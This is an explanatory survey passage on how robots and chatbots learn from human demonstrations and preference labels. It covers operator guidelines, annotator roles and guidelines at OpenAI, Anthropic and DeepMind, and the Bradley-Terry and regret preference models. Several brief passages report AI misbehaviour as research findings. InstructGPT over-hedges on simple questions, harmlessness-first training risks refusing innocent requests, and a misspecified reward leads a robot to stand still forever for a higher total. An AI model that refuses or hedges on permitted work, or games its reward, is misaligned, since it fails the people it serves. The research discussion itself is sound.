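A pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching and would have used the grass if she could, so it assigns a probability of 0 to the grass being allowed. If she was literal and the grass is allowed, the robot is certain of something false. The opposite mistake does less damage. When a pedagogic person avoids forbidden grass, a literal robot has more doubt than necessary but still correctly thinks the grass is more likely to be forbidden than allowed.

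Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff $U$. If the first subscript describes the person and the second the robot, with $P$ for pedagogic and $L$ for literal, then

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is defined as the best response to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because, with a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person. A robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching therefore never does better than one that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour.

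Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. The literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately even when people were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One likely reason is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. Simulating that mix of people lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which they say isn't enough to explain the whole result. They suggest helping people teach better instead of building more assumptions about teaching into the robot. For a project that infers rewards, asking demonstrators to teach while keeping the learner literal looks like the safer combination.

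### Rules for robot operators

Demonstrators need different instructions when a robot will learn by copying them. *TACMIND* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots with touch sensors, includes advice for operators on four aspects of a demonstration.

Operators should keep demonstrations short by avoiding unnecessary movements and corrections, because errors compound over a longer task. Their speed should change smoothly but need not be constant. They should move steadily through free space and slow down gradually before contact, because stops and sudden accelerations make their actions harder to predict.

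Shi and colleagues also ask for the same strategy in every demonstration of a task, which avoids averaging a left turn with a right turn. Finally, operators should choose similar actions in similar situations. An operator who always takes the same route to the can might still vary, for no reason, how close the gripper gets before she starts to close it.

Together, the instructions for picking up the can might be to go straight to it, slow down before gripping, approach from the same side every time, and always close the gripper at the same distance. Shi and colleagues support their advice with earlier research, including the consistency scores of Sakr and colleagues, but they didn't test the advice on operators. They had tried steering the robot by hand and found it inefficient and too imprecise for their tasks. Their demonstrations came from control programs that a coding agent wrote and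 debugged in a simulator, with human help.

### Matching an existing policy

Consistency becomes harder when new people add to an existing dataset. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, call a new demonstration compatible if adding it improves the policy, or at least doesn't make it worse. Retraining after every demonstration would be slow, so they estimate compatibility from a policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ trained on the first operator's recordings. This policy consists of five networks. If their predictions for a situation $s$ differ by more than a threshold, the situation counts as novel and any action is acceptable. Otherwise the score for an action $a$ is

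$$\mathcal{M} = 1 - \min\left(\frac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s)-a)^2}{\lambda},\,1\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, the value used in one of their tasks, a squared difference of 0.1 gives a score of 0.75, and a squared difference of 0.4 or more gives 0. New operators can therefore improvise where the policy's uncertainty is high, but have to follow the policy where its uncertainty is low.

Their interface first shows a new operator five examples of the original style. While she demonstrates, an indicator turns green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If too many actions score 0, the program rejects the recording and shows her the worst parts alongside a similar original demonstration.

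In one test, four people moved a robot arm by hand to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The first operator had always tilted the pan forward, and the policy trained on that operator's 15 demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. Adding five demonstrations from a participant who had no guidance lowered the success rate to 30% on average, while adding five from a participant with guidance raised it to 85%. Some of the unguided demonstrations tilted the pan sideways, and one resulting policy moved sideways and forward before failing.

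All four participants worked without guidance first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. A study using simulated nuts and pegs avoided this problem by randomly assigning 16 people to work with or without guidance, and the difference was smaller. Success was 15.7% with guidance and 9.6% without, compared with 13.3% for the original policy. Participants in the three studies rated working with guidance as slightly more demanding.

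Guidance doesn't always produce the short paths that Shi and colleagues recommend. With the egg, unguided demonstrations averaged 264 steps and guided ones 278, because the first operator's style took 307. The experiment can't show which method was better, because Gandhi and colleagues didn't report training a policy on sideways tilting alone. It shows only that a few demonstrations of one method can spoil a policy that has already learned another.

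### Training and feedback for novices

People may not be able to follow the rules even when they understand them. In the first of two experiments in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024), 32 people with no background in robotics taught a simulated arm to reach a point by drawing the force to apply in each situation. After each demonstration, one group saw an arrow showing the correct force beside their own. Over eight rounds, the error in the robot's learned skill fell by about 69% for this group and didn't fall for the others.

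Across both experiments, trained participants improved by an average of 79%, and by 64% on a second skill for which they had received no training. The second skill was quite similar, though. It involved reaching a line instead of a point, and eight of the ten numbers that define the correct policy were the same. The arrows also required researchers to know that policy in advance, in which case a real project wouldn't need demonstrators. The method is useful only if the improvement carries over to tasks where nobody knows the answer. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) also reports better teaching on untrained tasks. (Researchers have tried training annotators in a similar way; see the section on preference labels below.)

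Feedback can instead compare a novice with an expert. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) score each recording for jerky motion, stalling, rapid opening and closing of the gripper, and movement close to the robot's limits, using thresholds taken from expert demonstrations. A language model then writes advice on what went wrong, where, and what to change next time. In a pilot with three novices, the one who received this advice improved faster than the other two, but may simply have been a quicker learner.

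A better interface can sometimes make demonstrations more consistent without any instruction. In *The Missing Touch* (2026), operators who could feel the shape of the contact between gripper and object gave more consistent demonstrations than those without that feedback, and they reported less mental effort as the feedback became more detailed. Telling operators to be more consistent is unlikely to help much if they are inconsistent because they can't feel what the gripper is doing.

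### What the rules can remove

A rule against unnecessary corrections can leave a policy with no examples of how to recover, as faultless driving did for ALVINN. Shi and colleagues allow movements needed for safety and robustness, but an operator can't easily tell which corrections a policy will need later. A team could ask operators to vary the situation but keep the method the same, such as by starting some recordings with the can on its side or the arm off course. This fits Belkhale and colleagues' finding that variety in situations is generally less harmful than noise in the operator's actions.

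Another option is to collect corrections separately. In another test by Gandhi and colleagues, people let the robot try the nut task and took over only when it seemed stuck or was making a mistake. The retrained policies averaged about 26% success whether or not people had guidance, compared with 13% for the original policy. The test had only four operators, but matching the first operator's style seems to matter less when people step in only where the policy is failing.

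Demonstrators might not need to be strictly consistent if the learner can represent several methods. Gandhi and colleagues tested this on the Square task by adding recordings from a second skilled operator. Success fell from 23.3% to 15.3% for a policy that outputs a mixture distribution over actions, and from 30.7% to 10.7% for one with memory. Mandlekar and colleagues' recurrent policy had both features and did benefit from mixed data, so the combination may be what helps.

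The rules can also exclude a better method that someone discovers later. A protocol based on the first attempts in Sakr and colleagues' button study would have required everyone to keep forcing the robot's shoulder joint to its limit. Gandhi and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the initial dataset shows the right way to do the task. If the first operator pours the cereal before the milk, the interface will steer everyone else towards doing the same. If the first operator always grips the can too near the rim, someone who grips it properly will see the indicator turn red.

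## Who sets the standard for annotators, and what are they told?

Gandhi and colleagues' interface could immediately show an operator whether her action matched the first operator's style. Annotators who judge text rarely get such direct feedback. They read a guideline, ask someone when a case is unclear, and may lose the work if they disagree too often with the people who check them. The developer has to decide how much of the standard to write into the guideline and how much to leave to the annotators' judgment.

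### OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind in 2022

Three companies set the standard for annotators differently in 2022. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues kept most of the control when they trained InstructGPT. They wrote the guideline, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a score of 6 for the written answers.

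Demanding much more agreement might have been unrealistic, because researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. It's also not obvious that the screening made the annotators more alike. A second group, which OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed with one another on 77% of comparisons, compared with 73% for the screened group.

The guideline for the final evaluation described good outputs as helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. One example of helpfulness was answering the question the user meant to ask, even if she worded it badly. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first at this stage, but annotators could prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the question concerned a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. The painkiller question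 is medical, so if the answer that asks about other medicines is safer, annotators should prefer it, even if a figure would be much more convenient. On a question about removing a wine stain, they could choose the quick answer.

Ouyang and colleagues describe truthfulness and harmlessness as "what we really care about", so they knew that the training labels, which put helpfulness first, followed a different standard from their own. They chose that standard for training because a model that puts harmlessness first must sometimes refuse requests. How much it should refuse depends on where a customer uses it, and the model might learn to refuse innocent requests too.

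The guideline also changed during the project. At first, annotators had to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the output, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output contains violent content or denigrates a protected class. They also corrected confusing or inconsistent instructions, but missed at least one. In their published guideline for judging toxic text, annotators rate how plausibly an output continues a passage, where 1 means "not at all plausible" and 7 means excellent. But in a later sentence, a score of 2 counts as plausible. That sentence is probably left over from an older scale of 0 to 2, which the guideline still mentions.

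A single line in a guideline can affect how the finished model behaves. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning answers that admit uncertainty. They suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. They didn't test their suspicion by retraining the model without that line.

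Anthropic left much more to its annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes the company's researchers as saying of "helpful" and "harmless" that they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They chose people for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and didn't filter them by agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be worth about as much for the money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Their stated aim was to test training techniques, and whose idea of harmlessness the labels contain matters less for that than for training a product.

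DeepMind asked narrower questions about its chatbot Sparrow. Annotators judged whether an answer broke particular rules, such as a ban on threatening statements or on financial advice. An annotator can say that an answer gives financial advice even if she thinks the advice is excellent. If a rule banned stating doses, she would mark the confident painkiller answer as a violation even if she preferred it. Whoever writes the rules then decides much of what counts as good, though annotators still have to decide what counts as a threat.

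### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne argues that developers often haven't decided what an annotator's judgement is for. In extension, one of the three roles he distinguishes, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. An annotator should answer as she thinks the designers would, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree.

In the evidence role, annotators know or notice something that the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as the maximum dose of a painkiller, or a community's view, such as whether its members find a word offensive. Designers may have better evidence of their own, but it is irrational for them to ignore the annotators' evidence because they dislike it.

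In the authority role, annotators have some right to decide. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions count because of who made them, even if the designers think those decisions are wrong. He doubts that a single annotator could have this authority just by doing the job. It would require a random or representative group, and the company would probably also have to agree to be bound by the group's decisions.

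The roles have different consequences for almost every practical decision. The table applies them to the painkiller project, with questions modelled on Coyne's.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to agree with the designers | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold labels or agreement between annotators | One verdict, treating disagreement as noise |
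| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this dose correct? | Agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or good judges of its opinion | Would most people find this answer irresponsible? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share of people on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot be able to answer like this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, perhaps starting from majority vote |

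Coyne notes that survey researchers have found that tiny changes to a question's wording can substantially change people's answers. The question "Is this answer harmful?" is compatible with every row of the table.

The last column depends on what disagreement between annotators means. Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority voting on questions of fact. If each annotator independently has a 70% chance of being right about a dose, the majority of three is right 78% of the time and the majority of eleven 92%. But if they share a misconception and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is right just 25% of the time, so adding annotators makes the result worse. When the question is what a community thinks, a 60–40 split is the answer, and a single verdict would leave out the 40%. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money, so nobody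 could tell whether annotators would have disagreed on those.

InstructGPT is mainly a case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues state that they were aligning the models to their own preferences as researchers and, by proxy, to OpenAI's. Coyne classifies Anthropic's project and Sparrow as evidence. His example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each annotator separately and lets a developer choose which groups determine a decision and in what proportions. The jurors decide individual cases, but the developer keeps much of the authority by choosing who sits on the jury.

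### Mixtures that contradict themselves

According to Coyne, authority and extension can't be combined. A company removes the independence that annotators' authority would depend on when it selects them for agreeing with it, trains them on its own worked examples and overrules them when they differ. Authority can be combined with evidence, however. People may accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random.

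Extension and evidence usually conflict, since an annotator can't follow both the designers' opinion and the facts when the two differ. Coyne allows an exception for designers who want annotators to track the facts, and this exception seems quite large. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wants a chatbot to repeat the researchers' mistakes about painkiller doses, so the sensible way to extend the researchers' judgement there is to hire pharmacists and leave their answers uncorrected.

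Coyne finds smaller contradictions in the 2022 projects. Anthropic's researchers relied on the annotators' own understanding but may have diluted it by discussing hard cases with them in a Slack channel. He also criticises OpenAI for testing how well candidates recognise sensitive speech, which suggests the evidence role in a project that was otherwise about extension. His objection fits the candidates' assessment of their own abilities, but not the flagging test, which was a case of extension because the researchers marked it against their own labels.

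A more common problem is that the guideline doesn't specify which role annotators have. Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator might apply what she takes to be company policy, another her own values, and a third what she thinks most people believe. He suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often agree so little (see the next section for other causes). The rest of the guideline partly answers his criticism with a page of definitions, examples and priorities. But for borderline cases, OpenAI tells annotators to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which depends on their own preferences, not OpenAI's.

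In 2022, Röttger and co-authors drew a related distinction between prescriptive and descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, all annotators apply the one view set out in the guideline, so a label that departs from it is an error. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views so that the project can record how those differ. For the painkiller project, a prescriptive guideline might require annotators to prefer any answer that checks for other medicines first, whereas under a descriptive one they would choose the answer they find better and the project would keep all the replies.

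Prescriptive annotation is close to extension, and descriptive annotation suits evidence about a community. The two distinctions still differ, because a project can be clear about whether it wants people's own views without settling what obligations it has to them. If 70% of a representative group prefer the confident figure, the dataset looks the same whether the developer ran an opinion poll or a vote. After a poll, the developer can note the result and still have the chatbot ask about other medicines, but ignoring the result of a vote would break an agreement.

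Coyne worries that companies will benefit from this confusion. A developer could claim to have deferred to experts or the public while choosing, instructing and overruling the annotators itself. People who had little control over a harmful answer would then seem partly responsible for it.

His main recommendation is to collect separate labels for separate qualities. Whether a dose is correct is a matter of fact, so experts should judge it. Offensiveness depends on a community's standards, so developers should consult the community. A representative group should decide whether a chatbot takes a position on a political controversy, while the company can choose the chatbot's tone. He gives two arguments for letting companies decide more than tone: they have a legitimate interest in how their products talk, and it keeps somebody clearly responsible. The argument against this is that a few designers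 would be deciding for everyone who uses or is affected by the system.

Separate labels don't determine how much each quality counts. Suppose pharmacists prefer the answer that asks about other medicines, but the people who judge tone find it cold and evasive. Somebody has to weigh the two judgments before training the chatbot. Coyne replies that a single label also contains a hidden weighting, and that developers can ask again who should decide it. That's a fair reply, but it leaves open who should decide.

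### Moving the standard into a text

Developers can also replace the annotator with another language model. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A model receives a question, some possible answers and a principle from the list, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices serve as preference labels. According to Coyne, early studies found that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback or better on benchmarks, and it is much cheaper.

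The standard then depends on the wording of the principles and how the judging model interprets them. If a principle is to prefer answers that check for other medicines before giving a dose, the designers have practically decided the painkiller comparison themselves. If the principle is only to prefer the less harmful answer, the result depends on what the model learned about harm from its training text. Coyne describes choosing the principles as extension and applying them as something like evidence or authority, a mixture that would often be incoherent with human annotators. In collective constitutional AI, a variant of this method, a representative outside group chooses the principles, and the model extends that group's judgement instead of the designers'.

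A written principle is easier to change than annotators' habits. If OpenAI had later decided to put harmlessness first in its training data, its contractors would have had to learn the new priorities and relabel the comparisons. With AI feedback, a developer can edit the principle and rerun the judging model. Writing a principle down doesn't remove ambiguity, though (see the section on how precisely a standard can be written down).

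Companies have also written longer documents about how their models should behave. The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) was partly based on documents the company had already used for RLHF. OpenAI intended it as a guideline for researchers and annotators creating training data, but had not yet used it in that form. The company was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. In the October edition of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI says it is training its models to follow the document's principles, but that the models it sells do not yet fully reflect them.

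An admission like that is possible only when the standard is separate from the labels. If a chatbot gives a dangerous dose, critics can ask whether it departed from the document or whether the document is wrong, and the two problems need different fixes. When the only standard is what the annotators prefer, as in the painkiller project described earlier, critics have no separate standard to compare the chatbot's answer with. Outsiders still can't check everything, because OpenAI says the public version may leave out some details.

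### What contractors are told now

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations with ChatGPT. His employer, the news site 404 Media, saw instruction guides, internal chat channels and the rating system. Contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and criticise several possible replies. Writing the summary first makes them commit to an interpretation, and it presumably lets a reviewer see whether a strange rating came from a misunderstanding. According to one guide, replies should show an understanding of the user's intent, be helpful and accurate, and have a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style.

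"Appropriately warm" is open to interpretation, but other rules are more specific. According to *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, Tom's Hardware's summary of the 404 Media report, ChatGPT is allowed to write that it found some information, but not that it knows what something feels like or has worked as a chef. Contractors also look for flattery, patronising phrases and too many emojis. They flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, so a friendly, well-organised answer with a slightly wrong dose could do well. This roughly follows Coyne's recommendation to separate style from facts, provided that somebody else checks the facts. Tom's Hardware infers that another team does, but has no direct evidence.

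One reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. OpenAI's guideline also changed during the InstructGPT project, so revisions aren't necessarily a sign of carelessness. But labels from different months may follow different standards, and a reward model trained on all the labels would have to fit all of those standards unless the developer records which version of the guideline each annotator used.

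Until December 2024, Google let its contractors skip prompts if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or maths. Ouyang and colleagues had generally told their annotators to skip such cases too. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, says contractors were then told not to skip prompts that need specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understand and note that they lack the expertise. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to somebody better able to do it.

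Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help measure how well its systems work. This is a reasonable defence if whoever uses the ratings reads the notes. A contractor with no medical knowledge can tell whether the painkiller answer is easy to follow. If her rating later goes into an average for overall quality, a clear but dangerous answer will raise that average.

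Time limits also affect the standard. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Guardian investigation of people who rate Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. One worker described pressure to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, which she said led to anxiety and panic attacks. In ten minutes, a rater can easily decide which of two short answers is more pleasant but may not have time to check several medical claims in a long one, so the limit favours answers that look right, even if the guidelines ask for accuracy.

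Some contractors receive their guidelines through a vendor. Futurism, citing the magazine *Inc.*, describes safety guidelines from the data-labelling company Surge AI, which were last updated in July 2024 and include sections on medical advice, hate speech and violence. Surge AI hires contractors through a subsidiary to train commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude. An annotator may therefore be following a document that the public, including the chatbot's users, has no reason to know about.

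Most of this evidence comes from leaked documents and a few workers who spoke to journalists. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former employees out of thousands, and people with complaints are probably more likely to talk. The annotators Ouyang and colleagues surveyed were more positive. They generally enjoyed the task, thought the pay was fair and appreciated how much the researchers communicated with them, although some found the work repetitive. But only 19 people answered, and the researchers who ran the survey were also paying them. These annotators also worked in a team of about 40 and could ask the researchers questions in a chat room, so their working conditions were very different from those on a project with thousands of people.

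### Gold labels and hidden tests

With so many contractors, developers need a way to check who is following the guideline. They commonly mix in comparisons that the designers have already given gold labels, without telling annotators which ones these are. They then count how often each annotator gives the expected answer, and retrain or remove those who fall below a threshold.

A short test misclassifies many annotators. Suppose annotators pass if they agree with the designers on at least 75% of the hidden comparisons, or 15 out of 20. An annotator who agrees with the designers 80% of the time in the long run has about a 20% chance of failing, and one who agrees only 65% of the time has about a 25% chance of passing. With 100 hidden comparisons, the better annotator's chance of failing falls to about 9%, but the designers have to write five times as many gold labels.

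A longer test can't help if the gold labels are wrong. Suppose the designers prefer the confident answer to the painkiller question because they haven't thought about cold remedies. An annotator who used to work in a pharmacy keeps choosing the answer that asks about other medicines, so she fails the test and loses her place. The remaining annotators then agree more with the designers and with each other, even though the project has lost the person who could have corrected the labels.

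This is the intended result under extension, because she was supposed to reproduce the designers' judgement, but under the evidence role it throws away the best evidence available. A project could reduce this risk by asking the annotator why she disagreed with a gold label, and changing the label if her answer is convincing. It could also keep gold labels for questions that somebody can check independently, such as whether the stated dose matches the leaflet.

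Gold labels are better at catching annotators who aren't trying. Someone who picks one of two answers at random has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 questions right. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, relaying another 404 Media report, quotes a contractor for several companies who admitted to sometimes choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output.

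Contractors who secretly let a chatbot do the work are much harder to catch this way, because the chatbot may know the designers' preferences quite well. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several of OpenAI's contractors have lost their jobs for it. According to IBTimes Australia, auditors must not use AI detectors, which the guidelines call unreliable. They look for signs such as repetitive phrasing, frequent em dashes and unusually fast work, and they must not tell the contractor what made them suspicious. Contractors therefore can't know the whole standard auditors apply, and someone who naturally writes quickly and often uses em dashes may have trouble defending herself.

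Mercor, a firm that supplies some of the reviewers, told 404 Media that it hires experts for "their expertise and judgement", which implies that clients are paying for something the designers and their models don't already have. That is a reason to object when annotators use a chatbot, even one that accurately reproduces the designers' judgement. This use also differs from deliberate AI feedback. A developer who uses constitutional AI chooses the judging model and the principles it applies. When a contractor pastes the two painkiller answers into a chatbot, the label depends on a model and a prompt that nobody at the company chose, and the dataset records it as a human preference.

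## What does a preference label measure?

A preference label looks the same whether a pharmacist, a bored contractor or a chatbot made the choice. Training turns many such labels into scores. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the model assumes that an annotator picks A with probability

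$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality for a choice between two options, with $\beta$ fixed at 1. Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An option that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance.

Developers don't know the scores, so they train a network $r_\theta$ to make the recorded choices probable. For each question $x$, with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the reward model's loss adds up

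$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The label adds about 0.13 to the loss if the network scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

### Weak preferences and conflicting standards

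Suppose A is the painkiller answer that asks about other medicines, B is the one that gives a figure, and 70% of labels favour A. The loss is lowest when the model also predicts 70%, which requires

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

Very different groups of annotators could produce this number. In one group, every annotator might find the two answers about equally good and pick A seven times out of ten. In another, 70% might put safety first and always pick A, while 30% put convenience first and always pick B. The difference in score is 0.85 for both groups.

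A developer should treat these cases differently. If everyone has a weak preference, nobody will mind much which answer the chatbot gives. If the annotators hold conflicting standards, a large group will think the chatbot is wrong whichever answer it gives, and somebody has to choose between the standards or let the chatbot adapt to the user. The reward model can't distinguish the two cases, and reinforcement learning makes answer A more likely in both.

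The labels also leave out how much each annotator cares. If the split were reversed, with 70% mildly preferring the convenience of a figure and 30% convinced it was dangerous, the figure would be ahead by the same 0.85.

Asking the same annotators again would help show whether they apply a fixed standard, but few projects pay for this. An annotator who picks A 70% of the time makes the same choice twice in 58% of cases ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), while one with a fixed standard always does.

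### What people compare in an unfinished task

With a robot, annotators often compare short clips of a longer task, and it isn't obvious what they are comparing. The most common assumption is that they add up the reward the robot earns during the clip, which researchers call the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the robot's choices fell short of the best available ones. They call this shortfall regret. If each action has a predictable effect, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

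$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the robot could still earn from situation $s$.

Suppose the gripper is five steps from a can and gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the can. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the can, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so if preferences depend on partial return, annotators should be split evenly. The first clip ends three steps from the can and has a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$. If the Bradley–Terry formula uses negative regret as the score instead, 98% of choices should favour the first clip.

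Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it hasn't lost anything yet. To test which assumption fits people better, they collected preferences from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about clips of a delivery game. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did, and the rewards learned by assuming regret led to better driving.

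Regret also has a theoretical advantage. With unlimited labels from people who judge by regret, the inferred reward always has the same best policies as the true one. Knox and colleagues prove that partial return can't guarantee this. For example, a robot might have to choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who compares outcomes without error will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing for either prize, so their labels can't show whether the robot should gamble. Someone who judges by regret would rank the gamble above the safe option when the prize is 11, even after watching it lose.

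That is difficult for annotators, since people often judge a decision by how it turned out. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise good decisions and prefer them to lucky ones. They suspect that people can judge either the decision itself or its outcome, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge.

Another problem with partial return is that adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total. But it turns a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, and a robot that gets 1 for every step until it reaches the can will never pick it up. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret while the algorithm assumes partial return. The "reward" the algorithm learns is then the advantage of each action,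 which is 0 for a step towards the can, −1 for standing still and −2 for a step away. A robot that maximises the total of these numbers still goes to the can, but if training happens to add more than 1 to each of them, it gets a higher total by standing still forever.

Chatbot developers have mostly been able to ignore this dispute because their annotators usually compare single complete answers, for which the assumptions are nearly the same in practice. The dispute could matter more as developers train on whole conversations. In the first turn of the painkiller conversation, for example, a chatbot that asks about other medicines may have chosen the best possible response, even though it hasn't yet given the user anything.

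### Training annotators to fit the formula

If people can judge clips in more than one way, developers can choose a formula that describes how annotators already judge, or try to get annotators to judge as a chosen formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second option in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants first learned the rewards in a delivery game, such as 50 points for reaching the destination and a point lost for each move. The researchers could therefore calculate which clip each formula ranked higher, while the learning algorithm received only the participants' choices.

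In the first experiment, 39 people saw the partial return of each clip, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use these numbers. The choices of each group that saw a measure fitted that measure significantly better than the control group's did ($p<0.01$). Rewards learned from these two groups' labels also led to near-optimal play more often, except that showing partial return made no difference when the most labels were used. A real project couldn't copy this, because calculating the numbers requires already knowing the reward that the project is trying to learn from the labels.

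The second experiment is more realistic. Participants learned to calculate one of the measures, practised with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs of clips without seeing any numbers. Although each group had only ten people, training made their choices fit the intended formula significantly better. Training on regret also improved the learned rewards, but training on partial return led to comparatively poor ones, even when the algorithm assumed partial return.

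The benefits were less reliable when participants trained on one game and then judged clips from another. Those who had learned partial return kept using it, while those who had learned regret fitted their formula no better than people without training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a new game tired people out, and those participants did report more trouble concentrating. In a further experiment, the researchers changed only the question, which in its basic form was "Which path do you prefer?" This worked for some formulas in some settings. (The significance tests show that the shifts were unlikely to be due to chance, not that they were large.)

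Training annotators so that their labels fit the formula better doesn't necessarily make the labels a better measure of what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aren't trying to change what people want, only how they turn it into choices. In the game they can check the labels, because participants were supposed to pursue a known reward, and better labels help the algorithm recover it. By that test, training people on regret improved the labels and training them on partial return didn't, although both made the labels fit the formula better.

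The painkiller answers have no known reward to check against. Teaching annotators to think about what the user will do next, instead of how pleasant the answer is to read, might help them apply a standard they already hold. Teaching them to pick whichever answer asks about other medicines would replace their standard with the designers'. This can be a legitimate aim (Coyne would call it extension), but the labels would no longer be evidence of what the annotators think. Both kinds of training would make the labels easier to predict, so a developer can't tell from a reward model's accuracy whether training helped annotators apply their own standard or replaced it.

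Annotators who are left alone may not give honest labels either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their choices when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

### Labels without a settled preference

All of this assumes that the annotator has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often don't have one. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Some responses are non-attitudes, which people give only because somebody asked. Others are constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Still others are measurement artefacts, for instance when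 the annotator misread the task, and only the rest are genuine preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these in two datasets of ratings out of 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers. In *PluriHarms* (2026), Americans rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were.

The PRISM dataset contains 44 cases in which the same person rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artefacts, and one case as a genuine but unsettled view.

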